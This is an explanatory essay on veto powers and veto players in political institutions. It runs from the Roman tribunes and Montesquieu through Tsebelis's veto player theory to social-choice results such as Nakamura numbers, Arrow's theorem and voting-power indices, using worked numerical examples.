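# Veto Players, Mutual Vetoes and Minority Vetoes in Political Institutions

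## What a veto is and what it protects

A veto is the power to stop a collective decision that others want to take. A president uses one by refusing to sign a bill, and a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council uses one by voting against a resolution. The holder can keep a proposal from taking effect but cannot put a different one in its place. Political scientists use the broader term "veto player" for any person, party or body whose agreement is needed to change policy, whether or not a constitution contains the word "veto".

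In Book 11 of *The Spirit of the Laws*, published in 1748, Montesquieu distinguished the power to enact laws from the power to stop them. He called the right to make a rule or amend someone else's the "power of resolving", and the right to annul what someone else has resolved the "power of rejecting". Whoever has the power of rejecting may also approve a measure, but approving it only means declaring that they won't reject it. Montesquieu thought that a king should take part in lawmaking only by rejecting. He argued that the king needed this power to keep the legislature from stripping him of authority, but that liberty would be lost if he also had the power of resolving, because he would then both make the laws and carry them out.

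A veto primarily protects the status quo, meaning the policy in force when someone makes a proposal. For this reason, Elliot Bulmer (2017), in *Presidential Veto Powers*, a guide for people drafting constitutions, calls the presidential veto essentially reactive. Bulmer adds that a skilful president can bargain with it, since a legislature that needs the president's signature has reason to offer something in return.

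### The Roman tribunes

*Veto* is Latin for "I forbid". In Rome the power belonged above all to the tribunes of the plebs, whom the common citizens (plebeians) elected to defend them against the hereditary nobility (patricians). According to tradition, the office began in 493 BC, after plebeians burdened with debt walked out of the city and refused to return without it.

The tribunes' power was narrow at first. According to the entry *Intercessio* (the Roman name for the act) in Smith's dictionary of antiquities, they stepped in to prevent a wrong against a person in their presence. By the second century BC, their power was much broader. The Greek historian Polybius, in *Rome at the End of the Punic Wars*, reported that a single tribune could suspend the Senate's deliberations and even prevent it from meeting. Montesquieu thought the power went too far because the tribunes could halt the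 daily work of government as well as new laws.

In 133 BC Rome had ten tribunes, and any one of them could block the other nine. Plutarch wrote in *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus* that "the wishes of the majority avail nothing if one tribune is in opposition". When the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed a land reform that year, influential men pressed a reluctant colleague, Marcus Octavius, to block it. There was no procedure for overriding Octavius, so Tiberius proposed a law to remove him from office. Plutarch describes Tiberius halting the vote when seventeen of the thirty-five tribes had voted for removal, one short of a majority, and embracing Octavius in a last attempt to change his mind. Octavius refused, and the assembly removed him.

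### How a voting rule creates a veto

A constitution can create vetoes without mentioning them. If a decision needs the vote of every member, each member has a veto. If it needs more than a simple majority, any large enough minority has one. In a body of 100 members where a proposal needs 60 votes, 41 members can block it, because the other 59 are one vote short. A group large enough to block a proposal is called a blocking minority. Where a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, the smallest blocking minority has *n* − *q* + 1 members.

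| Rule in a body of 100 | Votes needed to pass | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 |
| Three fifths | 60 | 41 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 |
| Three quarters | 75 | 26 |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 |

Absences also matter when the rule counts votes against the whole membership and not just those present. Alexander Hamilton (1787), in *The Federalist 22*, a newspaper essay arguing for the proposed United States Constitution, described this problem in the existing Congress. The most important resolutions needed the votes of nine of the thirteen states, so it took five to block one when all attended. But states were often absent, and when only nine attended, any one of them could block such a resolution. Hamilton complained that a sixtieth part of the Union, about the proportion of Delaware and Rhode Island, had several times done so.

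A supermajority rule gives a veto to any minority large enough to block a decision. If that takes 41 of 100 members, those who block a tax bill may have little in common with those who block a treaty, and a religious or linguistic minority with 15 seats needs 26 allies to block either. Some constitutions therefore give vetoes to particular communities by name. When several communities can each block decisions, usually on matters vital to them, the arrangement is called a mutual veto.

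### Kinds of veto

Vetoes differ first in who holds them. A Roman tribune held an individual veto, and each member of a body that decides by unanimity has one too. A blocking minority or a recognised community holds a group veto. An institutional veto belongs to an office, such as a presidency, or to a body, such as a second chamber of parliament. A body needs its own rule for deciding whether to use its veto. For example, a second chamber of 101 members that votes by simple majority blocks a bill only when at least 51 of them reject it.

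Some actors get their veto from politics rather than from a constitution. *Veto Players* (2013), a chapter of the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, gives the example of a party that joins a governing coalition. No law requires the party's consent to each bill, but the coalition usually cannot act without that consent.

Vetoes also differ in strength. Other participants have no procedure for overcoming an absolute veto. Some vetoes can be overridden, often by a larger majority. The US Congress, for example, can enact a bill over the president's objection if two thirds of each house vote for it again. A suspensive veto only delays a decision or returns it for reconsideration, and presidents in many European republics have no stronger veto. Weaker vetoes may be used more often. Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 73*, expected that a president afraid to defeat a law alone would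 still be willing to return it for reconsideration.

The third difference is scope. A veto may cover every decision or only listed subjects, such as language, schooling or constitutional amendments. Some presidents may veto a bill only on constitutional grounds, while others may veto it because they dislike the policy. Scope also depends on whether the holder can reject part of a proposal. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, points out that the US president must accept or reject a bill as a whole, so Congress can combine provisions the president dislikes with others the president badly wants. An item veto, which lets the president strike out single provisions, removes that advantage.

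### Vetoes that nobody casts

A veto can change a decision without anyone using it. Miller shows this with a model, illustrated here with invented numbers. A tax is set at 10 per cent. The legislature wants 20, the president wants 13, and each prefers a rate closer to its own target. The president will accept anything between 10 and 16, because 16 is as far from 13 as 10 is. If the legislature ignores the president's preferences and passes 20, the president vetoes it and the tax stays at 10, although both sides would have preferred 15.

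A legislature that looks ahead passes a rate just under 16, and the president signs it. Political scientists call the rates between 10 and 16 the winset, the policies that everyone whose agreement is required prefers to the status quo. The president's veto power has kept the tax about four points below the legislature's target without being used. The president can do better still by convincing the legislature that any rate except 13 will be vetoed. The legislature would then pass 13, which it prefers to 10.

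The number of vetoes cast is a poor measure of how much the veto power matters. Hamilton noted that British kings no longer refused bills from Parliament and instead used their influence to block unwelcome measures before they reached the throne. In Miller's model, when each side knows exactly what the other will accept, there is no reason to cast a veto. Real vetoes occur partly because politicians misjudge each other. A president may also veto a tolerable bill to make later threats believable. A legislature may pass a popular bill in the hope that a veto will embarrass the president in front of voters.

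### What happens if nothing passes

Suppose each of the three districts on a town council has a veto. A bylaw forbids building on the flood meadow, and it stays in force until the council changes it. Two districts want to repeal it, but the third, which lies downstream, refuses, so the meadow stays empty.

The same council must also pass a new school budget before the current one expires on 30 June. Two districts vote for it and the third refuses. On 1 July the schools have no money and close. One district has again blocked the other two under the same voting rule, but this veto ended what the town had, whereas the veto over the bylaw preserved it.

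The two cases have different reversion points, meaning what happens if the participants agree on nothing. For most laws the reversion point is the status quo, but the two differ whenever a law, budget or mandate has an end date, although many writers treat the terms as interchangeable. The reversion point also affects who needs a deal. The downstream district can let talks about the meadow drag on for years without losing anything. The district with the fewest schoolchildren has the least to lose from a closure, so as July approaches it can ask for a new bridge in return for its vote.

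Legislatures have used lapsing budgets in this way. Gary Cox, in *Government shutdowns are the worst kind of budgetary reversion*, traces the practice to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, when members of Parliament made the Crown's authority to spend expire every year so that the Crown would have to come back and bargain. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president can each block the budget, and parts of the government shut down if they fail to agree. In many other countries, last year's budget continues instead. Louk and Gamage (2015) advocate default budgets of this kind for the United States, drawing on several states that already continue spending automatically. Cox accepts that this would make deadlock less harmful, but warns that any change to what happens when no budget passes alters everyone's bargaining power, which makes it hard to enact.

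A law with no end date may still fail to preserve what its makers wanted. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) uses the term "policy decay" for the growing misfit between a fixed policy and a changing world. For example, a minimum wage set as a fixed amount of money buys less each year that prices rise. Someone who vetoes an increase preserves the text of the law but not the wage's purchasing power.

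Both kinds of reversion point appear in a Roman quarrel that Livy, in *Ab urbe condita*, places in the fourth century BC. The tribunes Gaius Licinius and Lucius Sextius proposed to relieve debtors, cap landholdings at 500 jugera (about 125 hectares) and open one of the two consulships, the highest offices, to plebeians. The patricians won over some of the other tribunes, who forbade even the reading of the bills, so the old laws stayed in force. Licinius and Sextius then used their own vetoes to block elections to the higher offices. Terms in those offices expired each year, and by Livy's account Rome went without the magistrates for five years. The patricians eventually gave way on the consulship. Livy wrote more than three centuries later, and historians doubt much of the detail, but his account still shows how two men who could block decisions but not impose them could obtain a reform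 by blocking something their opponents needed.

### The dispute over vetoes

The patricians used friendly tribunes more than once. In Livy's account of an earlier episode, the leaders of the Senate won over six tribunes with "persuasion, warning, and promises". Montesquieu, by contrast, regretted that the plebeians used tribunes to attack after obtaining them for their defence, according to the Dictionnaire Montesquieu. People have disagreed about vetoes in similar ways ever since.

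Defenders of the veto argue that it lets people block decisions that would harm them, when a majority could otherwise take away their property, language or political rights by a single vote. Hamilton valued the president's veto because it protected the office and checked laws passed in haste or out of partisanship. He conceded that it would also stop some good laws, but thought that stopping a number of bad ones would more than make up for this.

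Critics reply that the status quo may itself be unjust, and that a minority which profits from it can use a veto to keep its advantage. A veto holder can also block a worthwhile decision until it gets something in return, which is called hold-up. In *The Federalist 22*, Hamilton argued that when a minority can block public business that must go forward, the majority has to accept the minority's terms. He added that a foreign power that wanted to prevent a peace treaty would have fewer people to bribe under a two-thirds rule. In a body of 100, it would need 34 votes instead of the 50 needed under majority rule.

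Hamilton could hold both views because Congress could override the president's veto, while no one could override the blocking states. But a minority that fears the majority will want a veto the majority cannot override. The parties also usually disagree about what the veto protects. A landowner sees a veto over land reform as a defence against confiscation, while a tenant on the same estate may see it as the reason the land never changes hands.

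## How vetoes make policy hard to change

Miller's tax example had one legislature and one president. In most countries, more actors must agree before policy changes, in many different combinations. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) proposed a single way to compare all these combinations in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, and the 2002 book *Veto Players* (not the later textbook chapter of the same name) sets out the full theory.

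Tsebelis compares countries by asking whose agreement is needed to change policy. Those the constitution names are institutional veto players, and the parties in a governing coalition are partisan veto players. Tsebelis quotes a Danish liberal leader on governing with a party of very different principles: "We could stop everything we did not like." Earlier scholars had mostly compared countries on one distinction at a time, such as presidential or parliamentary, one chamber or two, and two parties or many. That helps little in comparing the United States, which has a president, two chambers and two loosely organised parties, with Denmark, which has a parliamentary government, one chamber and many disciplined parties.

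Tsebelis uses the term "policy stability" for the impossibility of moving far from the status quo. The central claim is that policy is more stable when a country has more veto players, when their aims lie further apart, and when each of them is more united internally. The third condition needs a qualification, which comes below. Policy stability differs from government stability, since cabinets can fall every year while the laws stay the same.

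### Three veto players on a line

Suppose the state can pay anything from 0 to 100 per cent of hospital costs. Three veto players have ideal shares of 20, 50 and 80 per cent. Each prefers a share closer to its ideal, and accepts any proposal at least as close to that ideal as the status quo is.

| Veto player's ideal | Accepts if the status quo is 60 | Accepts if the status quo is 90 |
|---|---|---|
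| 20 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 90 |
| 50 | 40 to 60 | 10 to 90 |
| 80 | 60 to 100 | 70 to 90 |
| All three | 60 only | 70 to 90 |

A status quo of 60 cannot change. Two of the three players want a cut, but the player at 80 refuses every cut and the player at 20 refuses every increase. If the state pays 90 instead, all three want a cut. The player at 80 is the hardest to satisfy and will go no lower than 70, so the winset runs from 70 to 90.

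Like 60, every value from 20 to 80 is stable, because any move down hurts the player at 80 and any move up hurts the player at 20. These values form the core, the set of policies that no coalition with the power to decide would agree to replace. Here, only all three players together have that power.

Removing the player at 50 changes neither result. A status quo of 60 still cannot move, and one of 90 can still move only as far as 70. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this absorption. The outer players absorb any player between them, because a change that satisfies both of them also satisfies that player. Removing the player at 80 instead shrinks the core to the values from 20 to 50, and a status quo of 60 can then move to anything between 40 and 60.

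Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. The distance between veto players often matters more than their number. If the player at 80 moved to 60, policy could move from a status quo of 90 to as low as 30. Five veto players spread between 40 and 60 leave a core 20 points wide, while just two, at 10 and 90, leave one 80 points wide. Many distant veto players rule out large changes, but having only one doesn't guarantee change, because that player may prefer the status quo.

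The winset shows which changes are possible, but which one happens depends on who makes the proposal. Suppose the status quo is 90 and one player can make an offer that the others must take or leave. The player at 20 would propose 70, the lowest figure the player at 80 will accept. The player at 80 would propose its own ideal of 80, which the others still prefer to 90. The two proposals differ by ten points. The difference is smaller when the winset is smaller. From a status quo of 84 the proposals would be 76 and 80, and from 60 it does not matter who proposes. Whoever proposes, the new policy is in the core, so the same three players cannot revise it later.

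Tsebelis argues that legislatures have more power over legislation in presidential systems and governments have more in parliamentary ones, the opposite of what their names suggest. In a presidential system the legislature usually writes the bill and the president can only accept or refuse it, while in a parliamentary system the government writes most bills and has many ways of getting them through intact. Tsebelis's example is President Clinton's health plan, which the administration spent two years drafting. Congressional committees then considered so many contradictory changes that nothing of the draft survived. The generalisation is rough, because scholars disagree about how much control presidents have over the agenda in different countries.

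### Two issues at once

Bargains often cover more than one issue. Tsebelis gives the example of a legislature that sets the budgets for defence and social security. Each player's ideal is a point on a plane, with defence spending on one axis and social security spending on the other. A player prefers any point closer to that ideal than the status quo is. These points lie inside a circle centred on the ideal and passing through the status quo. With two veto players, the winset is the lens-shaped area where their circles overlap. Adding a third veto player can shrink this area or eliminate it.

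If three veto players' ideal points form a triangle, the triangle is the core. Any move from a status quo inside it takes policy further from at least one player's ideal point, but if the status quo is outside it, some move will bring policy closer to all three.

Absorption works here too. A fourth veto player inside the triangle prefers a policy X to the status quo whenever all three corner players do. Tsebelis gives a short proof, using the perpendicular bisector of the line from the status quo to X. Every point on X's side of the bisector is closer to X than to the status quo. All three corners are on that side, so the whole triangle is too, including the fourth player.

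Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure how open a system is to change. A small winset close to the status quo allows only small changes, and if passing a law takes time and effort, the players may not bother with them. A large winset makes it more likely that at least one option will satisfy an outside constraint, such as a court ruling or a treaty.

### When a veto player is a body that votes

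A president has one ideal point, but a chamber or a party has many members, each with their own. On a single line, a body that votes by simple majority acts like its middle member. Suppose the player at 80 is a committee of five, with members at 60, 70, 80, 85 and 95. From a status quo of 90, three members accept a move to 70 and only two accept anything lower, so the committee's limit is the same as that of one person at 80.

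With two issues, majorities are less predictable. Suppose three legislators' ideal points form a triangle. If any two of them can decide, some pair can always agree to replace the status quo, wherever it is, but if each has a veto, they cannot change any policy inside the triangle. Policy is therefore easier to change in a parliament where any majority can form than in one where the same three parties always govern together and each can block change.

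Tsebelis handles such bodies with the yolk, a concept from voting theory. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every straight line with a majority of members on it or to its left and a majority on it or to its right. It lies near the middle of the group and is usually small. If its radius is *r* and its centre is at distance *d* from the status quo, every policy that a majority prefers to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. For a single person, *r* is zero and this region is the ordinary circle of radius *d*. When members are more dispersed, *r* tends to be larger and a majority might move policy further.

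This is why Tsebelis links internal unity to stability. However, the formula gives only an outer limit, so a divided body may, but need not, allow more change. Tsebelis uses it to explain why the US Congress rejected Clinton's ambitious health plan but could pass small changes afterwards. If the House, the Senate and the president were three individuals around the status quo, nothing could pass. Because the House and the Senate are divided bodies, small changes may be possible.

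Under supermajority rules, unity makes policy easier to change, not harder. If the committee of five needs four votes instead of three, the member at 85 has to agree to any change from a status quo of 90, so the committee will go no lower than 80. If the members were closer together, at 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84, the deciding member would be at 82 and the committee would go as low as 74. (Keith Krehbiel's theory of the US Congress is built on deciding members of this kind, called pivots.) So the claim that united veto players make policy more stable holds only for bodies that vote by simple majority, and only when more than one issue is at stake.

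A body can also need a supermajority in practice when no rule requires one. In a parliament of six equal parties where a bill needs the votes of four, if one party opposes every bill on principle, a bill needs the support of four of the other five. Governments of the French Fourth Republic (1946–58) often raised the majority they needed in a similar way at the height of the Cold War, by declaring that they would not count Communist votes in their favour.

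### Comparing countries

To count a country's veto players, Tsebelis first lists the institutions whose agreement the constitution requires. If the same parties always supply an institution's majority, he lists those parties instead. He then removes any player whose veto blocks nothing that the others would not already block. Britain has one veto player under a single-party government, because the House of Lords can delay bills but not stop them. By this count, Britain resembles Greece, and the United States resembles Italy, although Italy has a different type of government and party system.

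The number of veto players can change with the kind of decision. A French president can refuse to sign the government's ordinances but cannot veto a law. When President Mitterrand refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing majority, the majority passed the same measures as laws in parliament. If the president had come from the majority's own camp, his veto would have made no difference, because the other veto players would have absorbed it.

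Tsebelis expects policy stability to make governments unstable, because a coalition that cannot respond to a crisis is likely to break up. In a presidential system, where the president and the legislature serve fixed terms, the danger is instead that the regime itself falls, for instance to a military coup.

Judges should have more freedom to interpret laws when vetoes make legislation hard to change. Suppose that a court interprets the hospital law so that the state pays 35 per cent, where the legislators had meant 60. If the veto players prefer 20, 50 and 80 per cent, they cannot pass a correction, because the player at 20 prefers the court's version. The court can choose any reading between 20 and 80 without new legislation reversing it. Tsebelis illustrates the point with the US Supreme Court's decisions on school desegregation and reproductive rights. These are weak examples, because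 the Court based them on the Constitution, so Congress could not have reversed them by an ordinary law even with a single veto player.

The prediction about officials is less clear. An agency should have more freedom when there are many veto players, because they cannot agree to correct it. But Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell argue that agencies are less independent in presidential systems, because politicians there write detailed procedures into law. Tsebelis replies that both can happen. A single governing party can instruct its officials directly, so it doesn't need such rules. Several veto players would like to bind officials in advance, but they can impose only the rules they agree on. This reply is reasonable, but it means that we cannot predict how independent officials will be from the number of veto players alone.

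### Disputes over who counts

Minority governments, which lack a majority in parliament and need votes from other parties, are the hardest to classify. Tsebelis usually counts a single-party minority government as one veto player and leaves out the opposition. He argues that such a party usually stands near the centre, so it can look for votes on either side. He also argues that it has strong control over the agenda, and that in most countries this includes the threat to resign and force an election. Other scholars see the opposition as a powerful check on these governments.

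Scholars disagree about whether every party in an oversized coalition, which includes more parties than it needs for a majority, is a veto player. In Italy in the 1980s, five parties governed together although the Christian Democrats and the Socialists had enough seats between them for a majority. Tsebelis counts all five as veto players, because a small partner that the others ignore can resign and bring the government down. Kaare Strøm and Wolfgang Müller object that such coalitions often outvote individual partners. By 2000 Tsebelis partly agreed, accepting that a party that dislikes a policy but does not want a crisis over it is not a veto player on that policy.

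Steffen Ganghof's review of the field, *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003), traced the dispute over minority governments to an assumption about motives. In Tsebelis's model, a party accepts any improvement in policy that is worth the trouble of passing, however small. Suppose the status quo is 90, a minority government wants 75, and the opposition party whose votes it needs wants 40. The opposition prefers 75 to 90, so it accepts the government's proposal of 75, and its power to veto wins it no concessions.

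But parties also care about elections, and voters may credit the government for a reform that the opposition helped to pass. Ganghof describes this with a "sacrifice ratio". Suppose the opposition's ideal is 50 points from the status quo. If its ratio is 0.6, it will accept a policy at most 0.6 times that distance from its ideal, or 30 points. It will therefore accept nothing above 70, and the government has to offer 70 instead of 75. A ratio of one gives Tsebelis's model. A small coalition partner that badly wants to stay in office may have a ratio above one and accept policies it likes less than the status quo.

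Tsebelis answers that parties have already weighed votes and office when they choose their platforms, so in parliament they can act as if they cared only about policy. That seems doubtful where a party gains from a government's failure whatever the bill contains. How much a party gains from such a failure also differs between parties with the same formal power. Ganghof notes that minor parties and independents usually held the deciding votes in the Australian Senate of the 1980s and 1990s. They had almost no chance of winning government office, so they had little to gain from making the government fail and mostly used their position to amend its bills.

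### Disputes over what the players want

Tsebelis's circles also assume that each player cares equally about every issue and that players cannot make side payments. If one player cared only about defence and another only about social security, each could concede the issue it did not value, and they could agree on almost anything. *Veto Players* acknowledges that such trades happen but leaves them out because they would make nearly any outcome possible, and the theory would then predict nothing. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but it means the theory will overstate deadlock wherever players can easily compensate each other.

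Ganghof's broadest criticism is that researchers cannot observe players' preferences directly and often infer them from the behaviour they are trying to explain. They can also redefine who the players are. In Giuliano Bonoli's study of pension reform, a powerful British government made what looked like significant concessions, although in theory it faced no other veto player. Bonoli reconciled this with the theory by dividing the executive into several veto players. If researchers may adjust the list in this way, they can always find a veto player who fits the result.

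Preferences may also change. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, many other rich countries cut theirs, including Australia and New Zealand under Labor governments that did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich. Tsebelis took this as a sign that systems with few veto players adapt quickly to a shock. Ganghof replies that the shock must have changed finance ministers' beliefs about what high rates would achieve. A shock that changed minds across countries could also have changed them within countries, leaving extra veto players with no reason to resist. Australia is an example, since it cut its rates even though its Senate could block tax bills.

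The distinction between goals and policies also affects absorption. Tsebelis expects judges appointed by parties to matter little as separate veto players, because the parties will choose judges whose views lie between their own. German parties and judges agree that the state should tax different kinds of income equally, but the parties weigh this principle against revenue and votes and nearly always end up wanting exceptions. The Constitutional Court does not face these pressures, and Ganghof found that it became a crucial veto player on taxes.

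Statistical tests of the theory mostly use experts' judgments to place parties on a general left–right scale. If a test failed, a researcher could blame the scale instead of the theory, so Ganghof doubts that a successful test confirms much. Ganghof would treat the theory as a coherent framework that yields testable claims only after a researcher has specified what the players want. The geometry still holds, so veto players with ideal points of 20, 50 and 80 cannot agree to change a status quo of 60. In any actual country, however, it is uncertain where the players' ideal points are and whether they will change.

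In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) agree that more veto players make change less likely when the players meet only once, but argue that more veto players can make policy easier to adapt over time. In their two-period model, today's players can write a policy that nobody can alter tomorrow. A party that expects to lose its veto has a reason to do this, even though the country will then be unable to adjust when circumstances change. When there are more veto positions, each party is more likely to hold one tomorrow and has less reason to make policy unalterable. Their motivating comparison is between Chile and Argentina. They judge that Chile both keeps its policies more reliably and adjusts them better after a shock, which is hard to explain if more stability always means less flexibility.

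## Voting rules that contain a veto

As in the triangle example, whether three legislators can settle on a lasting policy depends on whether any two of them can decide or all three must agree. Game theorists call the groups that can pass a decision winning coalitions, and a list of these groups a simple game. In a committee of three that votes by majority, the winning coalitions are the three pairs and the whole committee.

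*The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008) defines a veto player as someone who belongs to every winning coalition. A rule with at least one veto player is collegial. For example, a three-member committee has a collegial rule if passing a proposal takes the votes of the chair and at least one other member. The chair can block any proposal but, unlike a dictator, cannot pass one alone.

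### How a veto prevents cycles

Suppose three councillors must choose what to build on an empty site.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | Library | Pool | Park |
| Blake | Pool | Park | Library |
| Casey | Park | Library | Pool |

Under majority rule, Avery and Casey would replace the pool with the library. Avery and Blake would replace the park with the pool, and Blake and Casey would replace the library with the park. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The core is empty because every option would be replaced by some majority.

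If Avery gets a veto, a decision needs the support of Avery and one other councillor. Blake and Casey can no longer replace the library, Avery's first choice, with the park, so the library becomes stable. If all three have vetoes, every option is stable, because no change would please all of them.

A member with a veto guarantees a stable option whatever the others want, as long as the number of options is finite and the member's own preferences contain no cycle. The proof takes four steps:

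1. Start from any option. If the veto holder prefers another, move to that one, and repeat.
2. Since the holder's preferences contain no cycle, this process never returns to an earlier option. Since the options are finite, it must stop, and it stops at an option to which the holder prefers nothing else.
3. To replace that option, every member of some winning coalition would have to prefer the same alternative.
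4. Every winning coalition includes the veto holder, who prefers no alternative. The option is therefore in the core.

The proof needs both conditions. For example, if there is no largest subsidy, a veto holder who always wants a larger one never reaches a stopping point.

### How many options a rule can handle

The Nakamura number of a voting rule without a veto player is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved that such a rule has a stable option for every combination of individual preferences without cycles exactly when there are fewer options than this number.

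Part of the proof resembles the one above. Suppose that for every option, some winning coalition would replace it with another. Because the list of options is finite, the replacements eventually return to an earlier option, forming a cycle with no more steps than there are options. If there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, the coalitions behind these steps share a member, who would have to prefer every step of the cycle. This contradicts the assumption about preferences. If there are at least as many options as the Nakamura number, some combination of preferences produces a cycle like the councillors'.

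Under a rule that needs 60 votes out of 100, each winning coalition can leave out at most 40 members. Any two coalitions together leave out at most 80, so they share at least 20 members. Three can together leave out all 100 and so have no member in common, which makes the Nakamura number three. In general, where a decision needs *q* votes out of *n* and *q* is less than *n*, the Nakamura number is *n* / (*n* − *q*), rounded up.

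| Votes needed out of 100 | Members a winning coalition can leave out | Nakamura number | Most options with guaranteed stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| 67 | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Any rule with a veto player | Never the veto player | Infinite | Any finite number |

Raising the threshold from 51 to 60 does not strengthen the guarantee, but it does let a smaller minority block proposals. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) points out that a cycle is possible even when all but one voter support each step. Suppose four people rank options A, B, C and D in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three of the four prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A.

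Kumabe and Mihara show that a rule without a veto player can have a Nakamura number above three only if the members can be split into two camps, neither of which can win. Each camp then has a veto over the other, so without an individual veto, a guarantee for three or more options depends on groups that can block.

When policies vary continuously over several issues, the limit applies to the number of issues instead. Norman Schofield and others showed in the 1980s that a stable policy always exists if the number of issues is at most the Nakamura number minus two. This assumes that the range of policies is bounded and that members judge policies roughly by distance from an ideal point, as in Tsebelis's model. A 60-vote rule therefore guarantees a stable policy when there is one issue, and a 67-vote rule does so for up to two.

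The 60-vote rule can fail to produce a stable policy when there are two issues. Suppose groups of 33, 33 and 34 members have ideal points at the corners of a triangle. Any two groups have enough votes to change policy, and both prefer some alternative to any policy that is not on the side of the triangle between them. No point lies on all three sides, so no policy is stable. With a veto player, there is a stable policy for any number of issues because the veto player's ideal point is always in the core.

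### What a consistent ranking requires

Kenneth Arrow asked for more than a stable option. He wanted a rule that would turn any combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking of all the options, with ties allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the rule must also respect unanimous preferences and compare any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions.

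One possible escape is to let the group be indifferent between A and B and between B and C but still prefer A to C. Allan Gibbard studied this proposal in a paper for a Harvard seminar that Arrow taught with John Rawls and Amartya Sen in 1968–69 (Weymark 2014, *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*). The published version, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard 2014), shows that the proposal leads only to a "liberum veto oligarchy", named after the veto held by each member of the Polish parliament. Gibbard's *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014) defines this as a unique set of people who carry any issue on which they all agree and produce a tie on any issue that divides them. Each member can therefore stop the group from preferring an option that member likes less. The oligarchy may consist of one person or of everybody.

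The council example shows why Arrow's stricter condition reduces the oligarchy to one person. Suppose Avery and Casey form the oligarchy. Both prefer the library to the pool, so the council does too. They disagree about how the park compares with each of these, so the council treats the park as tied with both. In a consistent ranking, two options that tie with the park must also tie with each other, but the council prefers the library to the pool. *Arrovian juntas* derives Arrow's theorem from a similar contradiction. Two veto holders who disagree about a pair of options leave it unranked, but the rule must rank every pair.

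Vetoes still arise when collective preferences need only be free of cycles, a weaker requirement than Arrow's. Keeping Arrow's other conditions, Blair and Pollak (1982) proved in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* that when there are more options than people, some individual can veto at least a critical number of the decisions between pairs of options. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100 per cent.

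Julian Blau and Rajat Deb had already proved a related result about groups in 1977. They added two conditions: the rule treats all options alike, and extra support never hurts an option. As *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) summarises the result, if we divide the members into no more groups than there are options, at least one of the groups has a veto. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) gives the example of five candidates and five equal groups of voters. If the rule also treats voters alike, every group of that size has a veto. Nakamura's formula agrees: to rule out cycles among five options, a body of 100 needs a threshold of at least 81 votes, which lets any 20 members block. (Hervé Moulin's proportional veto is a different way of giving blocking power to groups according to their size.)

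These theorems do not show that every workable institution needs a veto. Gibbard questioned the combination of conditions behind them. Arrow ignored preferences about unavailable options on the grounds that a choice should depend only on what is available. Gibbard argued that this reasoning undermines the further requirement that every choice come from a single collective ranking, fixed before anyone knows which options will be available.

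A council can also stop a cycle by voting in a set order and then closing the matter. If the councillors first vote between the library and the pool, and then between the winner and the park, they will build the park. If the library is held back until the last vote, they will build the library. Majority rule with a set order needs no veto, but whoever sets the order can decide the result.

### The price in equality

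Giving one member a veto makes the members' voting power unequal, and the Shapley–Shubik index measures how unequal it is. When members join a coalition one at a time, the member who turns it into a winning coalition is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal.

Take a council of 15 in which a decision needs nine votes, including those of five fixed members. This is roughly the rule of the UN Security Council. An ordinary member is pivotal only when arriving ninth, after all five fixed members and three of the other nine ordinary members. The chance of arriving ninth is 1 in 15. The eight earlier arrivals can come from the other 14 members in 3,003 combinations, of which 84 include all five fixed members. The ordinary member's index is therefore

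(1/15) × (84/3,003) ≈ 0.0019.

The ten ordinary members have a combined index of about 0.019. The five fixed members share the remaining 0.981, so each has about 0.196, which is 105 times an ordinary member's index. If any nine votes were enough, every member would have an index of 1/15, or about 0.067.

The index treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, although members of real councils have regular allies and opponents. It also scores members individually, so it does not show that any seven non-permanent members can block a decision together. A permanent member's share of whatever the council has to distribute depends on how the members bargain, so an index of 0.196 does not mean that it will get a fifth.

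### Dividing money when one member has a veto

*Voting and vetoing* (Winter, 1996) models committees whose members bargain over how to divide benefits, and finds that members without a veto get nothing in equilibrium. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) explains that this result is the limit as delay stops reducing the value of an agreement to members. A veto holder who can wait can refuse every poor offer, and the others cannot pass anything in the meantime.

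In a committee of three dividing 100 pounds, a randomly chosen member proposes a division in each round, and the proposal needs the votes of the veto holder and one other member. Each rejection shrinks the sum. If members use the same strategy in every round and the sum shrinks by 5 per cent each time, the veto holder gets 84 pounds on average and the others get 8 each. If it shrinks by half each time, the veto holder gets about 43 on average and the others about 29 each. Because members without a veto do better when delay shrinks the sum faster, Winter studied a deadline as a way to limit veto power. He also studied adding more ordinary members to the committee.

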